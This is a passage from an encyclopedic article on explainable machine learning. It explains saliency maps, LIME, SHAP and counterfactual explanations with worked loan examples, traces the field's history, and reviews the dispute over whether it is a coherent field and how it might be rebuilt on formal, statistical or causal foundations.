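# Is Explainable Machine Learning a Real Field? The Dispute over Its Uses and Value

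## What explainable machine learning is and what its explanations are said to be for

Explainable machine learning is research on methods that show people why a machine-learning model produced its outputs. A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a predicted risk of default. It uses a rule fitted to past examples rather than one written by a programmer. Research on explaining these models, usually called "explainable AI" or "XAI", grew as the models spread into lending, medicine, criminal justice and defence. Critics, many of whom have contributed to this work, doubt that it forms a real field. They complain that it has no agreed definition, no clear users and no measure of progress, and that its explanations can mislead people or serve no need.

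### Black boxes, interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Some models need no separate explanation. A lender might use a scorecard that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 15 for each missed payment, then approve applicants whose total is above a fixed cutoff. Anyone with the scorecard can check the total by hand. The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its decision rule directly.

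A neural network is much harder to follow. It passes its inputs through layers of small arithmetic units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights and sends the result onward. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Developers choose the design and the training conditions, but they typically do not set the individual weights, as Jessica Newman notes in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. A developer can therefore print out every weight and still not know why the network turned down a particular applicant. Larger networks can have millions of weights, but even a very small one has this problem. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam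 score.

Researchers call a model a black box when its workings are hidden from the person concerned or too complex for that person to follow. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, distinguish models that are opaque to their developers, to experts in the subject and to ordinary users. Even a simple scorecard is a black box to a loan applicant if the bank keeps it secret. A model with a simple form can also be hard to interpret. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that nobody can take in a model that just adds up weighted inputs if there are thousands of them.

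Researchers explain a black box with a post-hoc explanation, an account of the trained model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a simpler stand-in. The stand-in leaves things out, so its faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model actually computes, can vary. Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation of a black box can never be perfectly faithful, because if a simple stand-in matched the model completely, the model would have been interpretable all along. Ribeiro and colleagues accept much the same limit and aim only for an explanation that is faithful for inputs close to a particular one. Researchers call this a local explanation, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour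 as a whole.

### Feature attribution and saliency maps

A feature attribution gives each of a model's inputs, called features, a number for its share in one prediction. For images the features are usually pixels, and the result is a heat map over the picture, known as a saliency map. An image classifier gives each possible label a score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed the derivative of a chosen label's score with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. They ignored the derivative's sign and, for colour images, kept the largest value across the colour channels. Bright spots on the map therefore mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. A single backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives, so the map takes very little time to compute.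 Zeiler and Fergus used a more direct test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering parts of an image and observing how the classifier's output changed.

The derivative amounts to a straight-line approximation of the network around one image, and computing it requires access to the network's insides. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, also fits a straight-line approximation, but it needs only the ability to run the model. To explain the classification of a text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to the copies that stay close to the original. It then fits a simple model, limited to a small number of words, that reproduces the black box's outputs on this weighted sample. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches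 of similar pixels instead of deleting words. In symbols, the explanation of an input $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ mimics $f$ on samples that $\pi_x$ weights by closeness to $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity.

One of their examples was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the posts held out of training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

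SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, borrows its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ features in all, feature $i$ receives

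$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where $F$ is the full set of features. The bracket is the change in the average output when feature $i$ becomes known on top of those in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So the formula reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one moves the output, and averages over every order in which this could happen.

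Take a model that approves a loan only if income is high and debt is low, and suppose that each condition holds independently for half of all applicants. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. With nothing known about an applicant the average output is 0.25, since a quarter of applicants meet both conditions. For an applicant who does meet both, learning either fact alone raises the average to 0.5, and learning both raises it to 1. If income comes first it adds 0.25, and if it comes second it adds 0.5. The average is

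$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.375$$

and debt gets the same. Together with the baseline of 0.25, the two shares add up to the output of 1.

Lundberg and Lee call this property, that the shares always add up in this way, local accuracy. They also require that a feature missing from the input receive zero, and that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays level whatever the other features are. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values have all three properties. Calculating these values exactly takes a lot of computation because each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, so 15 features give 32,768 of them. In practice SHAP estimates the values, often assuming for simplicity that the features are independent. One of its estimation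 methods is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights and no complexity penalty.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which state how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she earned £45,000. This explanation does not describe the model, and the applicant can use it without knowing how the model works.

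Finding such a statement reverses the training procedure. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for an altered input $x'$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired output $y'$, and the second measures how far the altered input is from the real one. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. The proposed distance $d$ adds up the changes in all the features after dividing each by that feature's typical spread in the data. This measure favours solutions that alter only a few features and are therefore easier to put into words.

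The choice of distance measure affects the answer considerably. On the law-school data, a plain squared distance produced some students with grade averages above 8 and others with averages below zero. The first searches also gave race fractional and negative values, although the data coded it only as 0 or 1. The paper handles this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closer result. A decision can usually be changed in more than one way, and the nearest counterfactual may involve something the person cannot alter, so the paper recommends giving people several.

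For the approved applicant in the loan example, a counterfactual explanation would say that a change in either feature alone would have reversed the approval. The cases of two refused applicants under the same model show how much the two kinds of explanation can differ.

| Applicant | Output | SHAP share of income | SHAP share of debt | Smallest change that reverses the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
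| High income, low debt | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 | Either feature alone |
| High income, high debt | 0 | +0.125 | −0.375 | Debt |
| Low income, high debt | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | Both features together |

The last applicant is the furthest from a loan, yet her SHAP attributions are small. The model refuses three-quarters of applicants, so there is only a drop from 0.25 to 0 to divide between her two shortcomings. If she used the attributions to decide what to fix, she might pay off her debt and still be refused. They correctly divide the gap between her output and the average output, but she would need a counterfactual explanation to identify a change in the input that would have produced a different output.

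### From MYCIN to DARPA

Programs could explain their outputs before the present methods existed. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, used rules that people could read. Under one rule, which Wachter and colleagues quote, if an organism was gram-negative (a laboratory staining result) and round, there was strong evidence, rated 0.8, that it was *Neisseria*. Such a system could explain an output by listing the rules it had applied. People had already done the hard part, such as deciding which observations mattered.

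*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) traces efforts to make learned models understandable back to 1983, when Michalski proposed that the results of machine learning should be interpretable in natural language, and to the 1990s, when Craven and Shavlik extracted readable decision trees from trained neural networks. Interest grew again once large networks began to win image-recognition contests.

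The field's present name is generally traced to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals published on 10 August, described a four-year programme to start in May 2017. The programme aimed to develop techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. By end users, DARPA meant people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to investigate a recommendation further. The programme's manager, Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions such a person might ask a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?"

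DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tended to be the least explainable, and it wanted a range of options between the two extremes. It suggested three strategies: altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, developing better interpretable models, and inferring an approximate model of a black box by experimenting on it from outside, for which it cited LIME. It also asked for work on the psychology of explanation. Funding varied widely between teams. Charles River Analytics led a group with a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, while the researcher Shane Mueller received $808,450 over four years for work on theories of explanation, according to Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017). Afroogh and colleagues think the programme made post-hoc methods mainstream and left interpretable models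 as something of an afterthought, even though the call had given both equal weight.

European law also encouraged this work. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and scholars soon disagreed over whether it gave people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Malgieri and Comandé argued in 2017 for a "right to legibility", while Wachter and colleagues held that the regulation contained no legally binding right to explanation but suggested that companies could provide counterfactuals anyway.

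### Five purposes and their audiences

Martens and colleagues list five purposes for explanations. One is to win acceptance. A manager who sees that a model relies on sensible patterns is more likely to adopt it, which suits its developers and the organisation that wants it used. Another is to justify individual decisions. A bank that refuses a loan owes the customer a reason, and auditors and regulators may want evidence that the decision met legal and ethical standards.

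Explanations are also supposed to help people catch a model's errors when they have to act on its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor checks the list against her medical knowledge before accepting or rejecting the prediction. Another purpose is improving the model, which mainly serves developers. They might discover, for instance, that a model has been predicting illness from patients' identification numbers, which happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. The fifth purpose is learning about the world, the business or the model itself, which Martens and colleagues say is for everyone involved.

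Wachter and colleagues would add a use that is not listed separately. They want explanations to help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result next time. Later writers call such changes recourse.

One explanation will rarely suit all these people. Developers want detail that would overwhelm a loan applicant, and a version short enough for the applicant may not satisfy a regulator. In a Brookings commentary, Newman compares statements of purpose from engineering, deployment and governance, and finds that their priorities differ. Engineers stress controlling the system and steadily improving it, while policymakers stress protection against bias and people's agency in decisions about them, goals the other two groups do not list.

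Sometimes the interests are directly opposed. If a bank tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan, it reveals a threshold that it may regard as a trade secret. Martens and colleagues point out that when a card company explains why it flagged a payment, it also teaches fraudsters what to avoid. Winning acceptance for a model also conflicts with revealing its errors, because an explanation that helps people catch errors must lead them to reject some of the model's advice. DARPA's phrase "appropriately trust" covers both aims but gives no guidance on how to balance them.

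An explanation that serves the other purposes can also be of little use for learning about the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. A model may predict default well from features that accompany its causes but are not causes themselves. A faithful explanation of the model's output would then help a developer who is checking the model, but an economist would learn little from it about why people fail to repay their loans.

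## The case that it is not yet a field

Critics doubt that research with so many purposes and audiences forms a coherent field. Established fields usually have three things. The first is institutions, such as conferences, journals, courses and funding. The second is a shared set of terms and questions, so that two people who both say they study explanations mean roughly the same thing. The third is results that accumulate, because researchers can compare a new method with older ones, agree on which is better and build on it. Hardly anyone denies that explainable machine learning has institutions. The dispute is about whether its researchers share questions and whether their results accumulate.

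### Institutions and the size of the literature

The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence meets every year. Its 2025 proceedings, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Guidotti, Schmid and Longo), fill five volumes with 96 papers selected from 224 submissions. Biecek, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2025) report that the organisers also accepted 14 proposals for that year's programme for PhD students. A notice from the German research institute ATB, *4th World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists ethical, psychological, social and legal topics as well as technical ones for the July 2026 meeting. Funding has been available since at least the DARPA programme.

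The literature is large and growing. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, searched the academic database Scopus for publications mentioning both "machine learning" and "interpretable". They found 8,097 for 2025 alone, after a marked rise that began around 2018. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports counts from another database, Web of Science, for the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence": 934 publications in 2022, 1,274 in 2023 and 1,963 in 2024.

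Some of this growth reflects the growth of AI research overall. Five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). That is an average increase of about 26% a year, or nearly 60% over two years. The Web of Science figure more than doubled in two years, so work on explanations has probably grown faster than AI research as a whole, although conference papers and database entries are not strictly comparable.

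The exact size of the literature is unknown because the total depends heavily on the search terms, and one has to decide what the field is about before counting its papers. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) that Google Scholar returned more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) described a collection of only 5,199 papers, built by matching keywords and following citations.

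### One word for several aims

The best-known criticism on this point is an early one, Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton noticed that researchers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined.

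Lipton found five aims behind the demand for interpretability. Researchers wanted to win people's trust in models, find causes in data, learn whether a model would still work in new conditions, give people useful information for their own decisions, and check that decisions were fair. These aims have different requirements. If trust only means confidence that a model is accurate, good test results are enough and an explanation adds nothing. But judging whether a credit model will keep working takes other information, such as the fact that applicants can raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits without becoming any better at repaying. Ten years later, Martens and colleagues also listed five purposes, but only some match Lipton's.

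The properties that supposedly make a model interpretable turned out to be just as varied. Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency: a person can work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, can give each input and weight an intuitive meaning, or can understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance that it always reaches the same solution. He treated post-hoc explanations separately, since they can be informative without showing how a model works. Lipton showed that the definition determines whether linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are more interpretable than neural networks, as many researchers said they were. Mathematicians understand the training of linear models much better, but a large linear model can be harder to work through than a compact network. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy,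 and these may have little intuitive meaning.

He therefore asked researchers who called something interpretable to settle on a specific definition and provide evidence that it was met. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he complained that researchers had proposed technical solutions before anyone had worked out the technical questions, and that sometimes the only evidence of interpretability was an appealing picture.

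Several researchers have since tried to settle the terms, with little success. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) compares published definitions. In one, interpretability is a property of an explanation, and explainability covers everything people do to explain. In another, interpretability is the ability to present something in terms a human can understand, while explainability requires an interface that is both understandable and an accurate stand-in for the model. The survey then adds its own definition. *XAI Handbook* (2021) points out that some definitions are circular because they define "explanation" through "interpretation" and "understanding" and leave those words undefined. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia. Seven considered "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeable, and most of the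 15 wanted common definitions.

The confusion has practical consequences. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, describe a self-driving car that steers into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor data, the passenger wants to know that it was avoiding a person, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. Each of them would call the answer an explanation, so researchers can build something that meets a technical definition of the word but doesn't give its users what they need.

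### Explanations built for their builders

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) suggested that developers were mostly producing explanations for people like themselves. The subtitle of their paper, *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, borrows a phrase from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers designing for themselves rather than for users. Miller and colleagues argued that the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what would explain it to anyone else.

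Psychologists and philosophers had already studied how people explain things to each other, and a main finding was that "why" questions usually contain an unstated comparison. Someone who asks why Mr Jones opened the window may want to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, and "he was hot" doesn't answer that. An explanation method that ignores the comparison can give a true answer to a question the person didn't ask. People also prefer simple explanations, sometimes even over more probable ones, so an explanation can satisfy its audience without being right.

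To see whether developers used social-science research on explanation, Miller and colleagues examined 17 papers they judged to be on topic from a reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Eleven cited no such research, and only one had built its method on it. Fourteen presented something that the researchers could have tested on people, and four had done so. Miller and colleagues called this a light scan, and such a small sample is weak evidence about the literature as a whole. They also did not call for every paper to include an experiment with people, since other tests can be enough for a method in early development.

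For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts used terms such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". They searched within these for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback", which left 253 papers. After reading them, they concluded that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

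The real share is almost certainly higher. The search phrases did not include "user study", a very common name for such experiments, and some researchers who run one do not mention it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, in which about one in five of 300 papers from top conferences reported an evaluation with users. The search's omissions do not affect Suh and colleagues' findings about the 128 papers in the same way. Thirteen of these papers did not report how many people took part. Many of the studies only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative. Only 11 of the 253 papers cited Miller and colleagues, and five of those 11 had no human evaluation.

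### Methods without a purpose

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), Freiesleben and König write as frustrated members of the community. They list eight misconceptions, most of which others had already pointed out, and say they are repeating the criticism because researchers keep ignoring it. The first is that an explanation method needs no purpose. In the typical paper they describe, researchers observe that models are black boxes and that explanations are needed for trust or for finding bugs, but never specify who could use their method or for what. They present some theorems and a program, show pictures that look as a reader would expect, and then beat rival methods on a benchmark they invented.

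Freiesleben and König ask that each method have at least one purpose and a clear account of how it serves that purpose. They anticipate the reply that scientists may pursue knowledge for its own sake, and answer that without an accepted definition of explanation, only a purpose connects a method to the real world. If a method's inventors cannot think of anyone it would help, they say, the inventors should "trash the technique".

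An explanation's purpose also determines what it should contain. A counterfactual explanation meant to help a refused applicant get a loan next time should leave out her age, because she cannot become younger. If she wants to contest the refusal as discriminatory, her age may be the most important thing to include, so no single explanation can be best for both purposes.

This makes it hard to benchmark methods, and so to accumulate results. Developers can score an image classifier against the correct label for each test image, but there is generally no list of correct explanations to score an explanation against. Freiesleben and König say that researchers get around this by choosing some formal property, designing their method to have it, and then scoring other methods on the same property, even if those methods were designed for different purposes. The new method tends to win, but the result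 doesn't show whether it is an improvement. They suggest either replacing benchmarks with qualitative evaluation or measuring how well an explanation serves its stated purpose.

Freiesleben and König want better evaluation, but they count "every XAI paper needs human studies" among the misconceptions. The possible explanations are endless, so researchers need a theory of what counts as an explanation before they can choose which ones to test on people. On this view, a low number of user studies is worrying only when researchers claim that their explanations help people and never check.

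In the *AI Magazine* article *XAI is in trouble*, Weber, Johs and colleagues (2024) grouped the complaints into four problems: researchers disagree about the scope of the subject; its definitions are imprecise, incompatible and not widely adopted; the reasons researchers give for doing the work are problematic; and evaluations are limited and inconsistent. Weber and colleagues suspect that AI researchers have either fallen into the usual traps of interdisciplinary work or not been rigorous enough. The first possibility fits Miller and colleagues' earlier account, in which computer scientists took up a subject that psychologists and philosophers had studied for decades but used little of that research.

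### What 617 papers claim to do

The most systematic evidence comes from *Position*, a paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) for the machine-learning conference ICML. Several of them had organised a workshop in 2023 on practical uses of explanations. Srinivas (2026) recalls in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that they were surprised by how few papers on applications they received. They wondered whether such papers were also rare in the wider literature.

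Moshkovitz and colleagues collected papers from the 2023 and 2024 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS and the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences. They searched the abstracts for keywords to find candidates, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select those mainly about explaining models. This left 617 papers, and the language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers later applied the same questions to papers from a computer-vision conference, CVPR, and a language-processing conference, ACL.

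| The paper claims to | Average, main conferences | Range across six meetings | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% | 75–80% | 77% | 66% |
| Give a formal definition of its objective | 11% | 7–16% | 0% | 4% |
| Run a user study | 11% | 9–11% | 19% | 20% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% | 49–63% | 62% | 55% |
| Show a concrete practical benefit | 76% | 70–84% | 85% | 86% |
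| Compare its method with existing ones | 74% | 69–82% | 65% | 64% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 randomly chosen answers from the language model by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%). With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and the checks averaged little more than one for each of the 20 questions. Errors at this rate would not overturn the finding that most papers propose new methods, but they could seriously distort the smaller figures. If no paper had a user study and the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of them, it would report user studies in 12% of papers. It probably makes fewer mistakes on such a simple question than on whether a paper contains a formal definition. Random error is also a less likely explanation because the figures are similar across conferences, although a consistent bias could also produce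 similar figures.

Even perfectly accurate answers would only describe what researchers say about their own work. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge this and did not ask the language model to judge scientific merit. Just over half of the papers claim to test faithfulness, but the count does not measure whether the tests are any good. Three-quarters claim a concrete practical benefit, such as finding bugs. This fits poorly with their argument that explanations rarely influence real work, but the count does not show whether those benefits would hold up outside an experiment.

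The criticism is aimed at post-hoc explanations, but the paper's table shows that about half of the selected papers claim to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter mainly about post-hoc explanations. An interpretable model may have no separate explanation to test for faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. A low share of papers with formal definitions would be normal in a mature field, where most researchers use definitions that others have established.

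Moshkovitz and colleagues reply to that last point by pointing to missing definitions. Researchers have published many methods for producing feature attributions but have not agreed on a formal definition of a correct one. LIME's users must choose how closely the altered copies of an input should resemble the original, but they have no principled way to do so because nobody has specified what this choice is supposed to control in the resulting explanation. Counterfactual explanations are in a better position, because the goal of finding the smallest change that alters the output is precise enough for others to test and criticise.

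More generally, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, producing methods before deciding what the methods should achieve and how to tell whether they achieve it. As a result, it is hard to compare findings or build on them. They do not want research on methods to stop, and they exempt work on the insides of models when its main goal is scientific understanding. For everyone else they offer a checklist of five questions:

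- Does the paper define its goal precisely, with a use and an audience in mind?
- Could an experiment prove its main claim wrong?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal, instead of relying on a convincing picture?
- Does it describe a specific real-world use, beyond a vague promise to increase trust?
- Have people tried the explanation in the setting it is meant for, or, if that is impossible, have the researchers used a substitute test that others have validated for the task?

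Moshkovitz and colleagues cite existing research that meets each of the five requirements, though perhaps no single paper meets them all. Srinivas admits that their own papers do not always do so, and says that some of the questions will not apply to every project.

### Whether the foundations can come later

One reply is that this is how machine learning normally develops. Engineers found network designs and training procedures that worked well long before anyone could explain why, and theorists are still catching up. Explanation methods might develop the same way, as researchers try many ideas and work out the principles from those that succeed. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss this objection and two related ones. One is that new methods can help practitioners right away, while foundational work may take years. The other is that many existing methods may be too flawed to build a theory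 around.

Another reply is that a field does not need an agreed definition of its central term. Biologists still argue about how to define life and species, and biology is plainly a field. Some of the critics do not require such a definition either. Lipton wanted a definition for each claim rather than one for the whole subject, and Freiesleben and König would accept a clear purpose in place of a definition. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto by explanation researchers, concedes that unclear terms can hold back progress, but recommends starting from how people already use the words and judging proposed definitions against agreed criteria. Srinivas himself describes some of the problems as "growing pains of a nascent field".

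The biology comparison answers the complaint about terms better than the complaint about results. Biologists who disagree about what a species is can still check each other's measurements of population growth. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar point about deep learning. Its early methods lacked a theory, but anyone could see them improve because they made fewer errors on shared tests. One such test was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Srinivas recalls that everyone in computer vision accepted progress on it as progress in the subject. A researcher with a strange new idea could try it and soon find out whether it helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that explainable machine learning has no such clear signal, so trying more methods is more likely to add to the confusion than to reduce it. Most practitioners and researchers in their own survey said that explanations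 had helped them, but this does not show that newer methods are better than older ones.

This is a strong answer to the comparison with deep learning, but the signal may be missing partly because of what explanations are for. Lipton observed that people ask for interpretability when the scores used to train and test a model leave out something they care about, such as whether its decisions are ethical. If they could easily measure that, they could train the model on it directly and would have less need for an explanation. There may therefore never be a single test that does for explanations what ImageNet did for image recognition. Measuring progress on one use at a time is more realistic. For example, a lender that gives refused applicants counterfactual explanations can count how many follow the advice and later get a loan.

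## The case that the field can be rebuilt around well-defined questions

Some researchers accept most of this criticism but want to rebuild the field around the questions that explanations should answer. Four proposals for doing so appeared between 2024 and 2026. They differ on where the questions should come from and what counts as a correct answer.

### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, start from what explanation methods compute. A statistic reduces something complicated to a few numbers, as the median reduces a country's incomes to one. Explanation methods do the same to a model. Bordt and colleagues define a statistic of a function as any rule of the form

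$$(f,\ D,\ x)\ \longmapsto\ (s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

Here $f$ is a model with numerical inputs, $D$ is a probability distribution that describes how common each combination of inputs is, and $x$ is one particular input. The rule turns them into $k$ numbers, $s_1$ to $s_k$. To explain a lender's refusal, SHAP uses the lender's model ($f$), the population of applicants to average over ($D$) and the refused applicant's details ($x$), and it returns one number per feature. A saliency map needs only the model and the image. The definition is deliberately broad, and also covers a model's error rate on new cases and measures of its fairness, which people don't normally call explanations. Calling something a statistic establishes only what kind of object it is, and its inventors still have to show that it is faithful or useful.

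Researchers also have to show that a statistic has what Bordt and colleagues call an interpretation, meaning that it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Nobody can strictly prove this, because the intuitive concept is not mathematical, but some arguments come close. One is convergence, in which several definitions that look quite different turn out to be equivalent, as happened when mathematicians tried to define computability in the 1930s. Another is derivation, in which someone lists the properties that any formal version of the concept must have and proves that only one candidate has them all.

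Counterfactual explanations pass this test, according to Bordt and colleagues. They formalise the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?", and it is clear what they leave unanswered. A counterfactual for one applicant does not tell anyone else what to change. Feature attributions also start from an intuitive question, which features are important for this prediction, but the many methods often give very different answers, so they cannot all be formalising the same concept.

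Even if five methods disagree, one of them could be right, so this argument proves less than it may seem to. SHAP has some support, because Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have the three properties they set out. But those properties may not capture what people mean by importance. In the earlier loan example, SHAP gave small shares to both of the problems that one applicant had to fix, which most people would not expect from a measure of importance.

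Statisticians know that people easily misread even the p-value, a well-understood number. It is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. If a drug trial gives a p-value of 0.03, a useless drug would produce a difference at least that large in 3% of trials. Scientists often misread this as a 3% chance that the drug is useless. Bordt and colleagues argue that if trained people make such mistakes with a number that has an agreed meaning, they will make more with numbers that have no agreed meaning. For example, people have assumed that a model is fair because a feature attribution gave zero to a protected characteristic such as race.

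They therefore want each paper to name the specific questions its method can answer. They doubt that any single statistic will formalise something as broad as trust, and recommend using fairness measures to check fairness. They also doubt that benchmarks can supply an interpretation. A contest between the mean and the median on a collection of datasets would be absurd, because statisticians already know what each one measures and when it is misleading.

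### Defining a correct answer first

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should define what a correct explanation would be before they design a method. They object that Ribeiro and colleagues never specified which features LIME should highlight, so whatever LIME highlights counts as important by definition.

Their alternative has six steps. Researchers would find out what the people concerned need to know, for instance through interviews, and turn those needs into formal problems with requirements. They would then design a method, analyse mathematically whether it meets the requirements, and test it on data with known right answers. They would work on secondary qualities such as robustness only after that.

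As an example of a requirement, Haufe and colleagues offer the statistical association property:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score a method gives to feature $x_j$, and $y$ is the real outcome the model tries to predict, such as whether an applicant will repay. Under the condition, a method may mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with $y$. Haufe and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient for most intended uses. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations can all violate it, because an accurate model may correct one feature using another that is unrelated to $y$.

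The requirement concerns the world as well as the model, which is why Haufe and colleagues criticize counterfactual explanations while Bordt and colleagues cite them as a good example. A counterfactual clearly states what would change the model's output, but it may not identify anything related to repayment.

Researchers can test for the property using data they build themselves. In one experiment, they added artificial lesions to brain scans, so they knew exactly which pixels a correct explanation should highlight. Some methods are also designed to meet the requirement, such as Pattern, which relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. These are early signs that the process can work, although Haufe and colleagues concede two limits. Artificial data cannot cover every real situation, so it is more useful for exposing bad methods than for certifying good ones. Formal checks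 also cannot confirm that a definition matches what people wanted to know, so specialists from different disciplines have to agree on that.

### Causal models as the ground truth

Researchers often blame their disagreements on the lack of a ground truth, meaning a correct explanation to compare others with. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) argues that the ground truth exists and is the causal model of whatever system the question is about. A structural causal model has four parts, $\langle \mathbf{U}, \mathbf{V}, \mathbf{F}, P(\mathbf{U})\rangle$. $\mathbf{V}$ contains the variables of interest, and $\mathbf{F}$ contains an equation for calculating each one from its direct causes. $\mathbf{U}$ contains the outside influences that the model leaves unexplained, and $P(\mathbf{U})$ gives their probabilities.

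Suppose that a lender approves anyone whose salary and savings add up to at least £60,000, and that people's savings depend on their salaries:

$$\text{savings} = 0.5 \times \text{salary} + u$$

where $u$ is a personal amount that reflects thrift and luck. An applicant earns £30,000 and has saved £12,000, so the lender refuses her. An ordinary counterfactual that changes only her salary tells her she needs another £18,000 a year. The causal calculation first works out her personal amount, which is 12,000 − 15,000 = −£3,000. It then raises her salary and recalculates her savings. At a salary of £42,000 she would have savings of £18,000, so a rise of £12,000 is enough.

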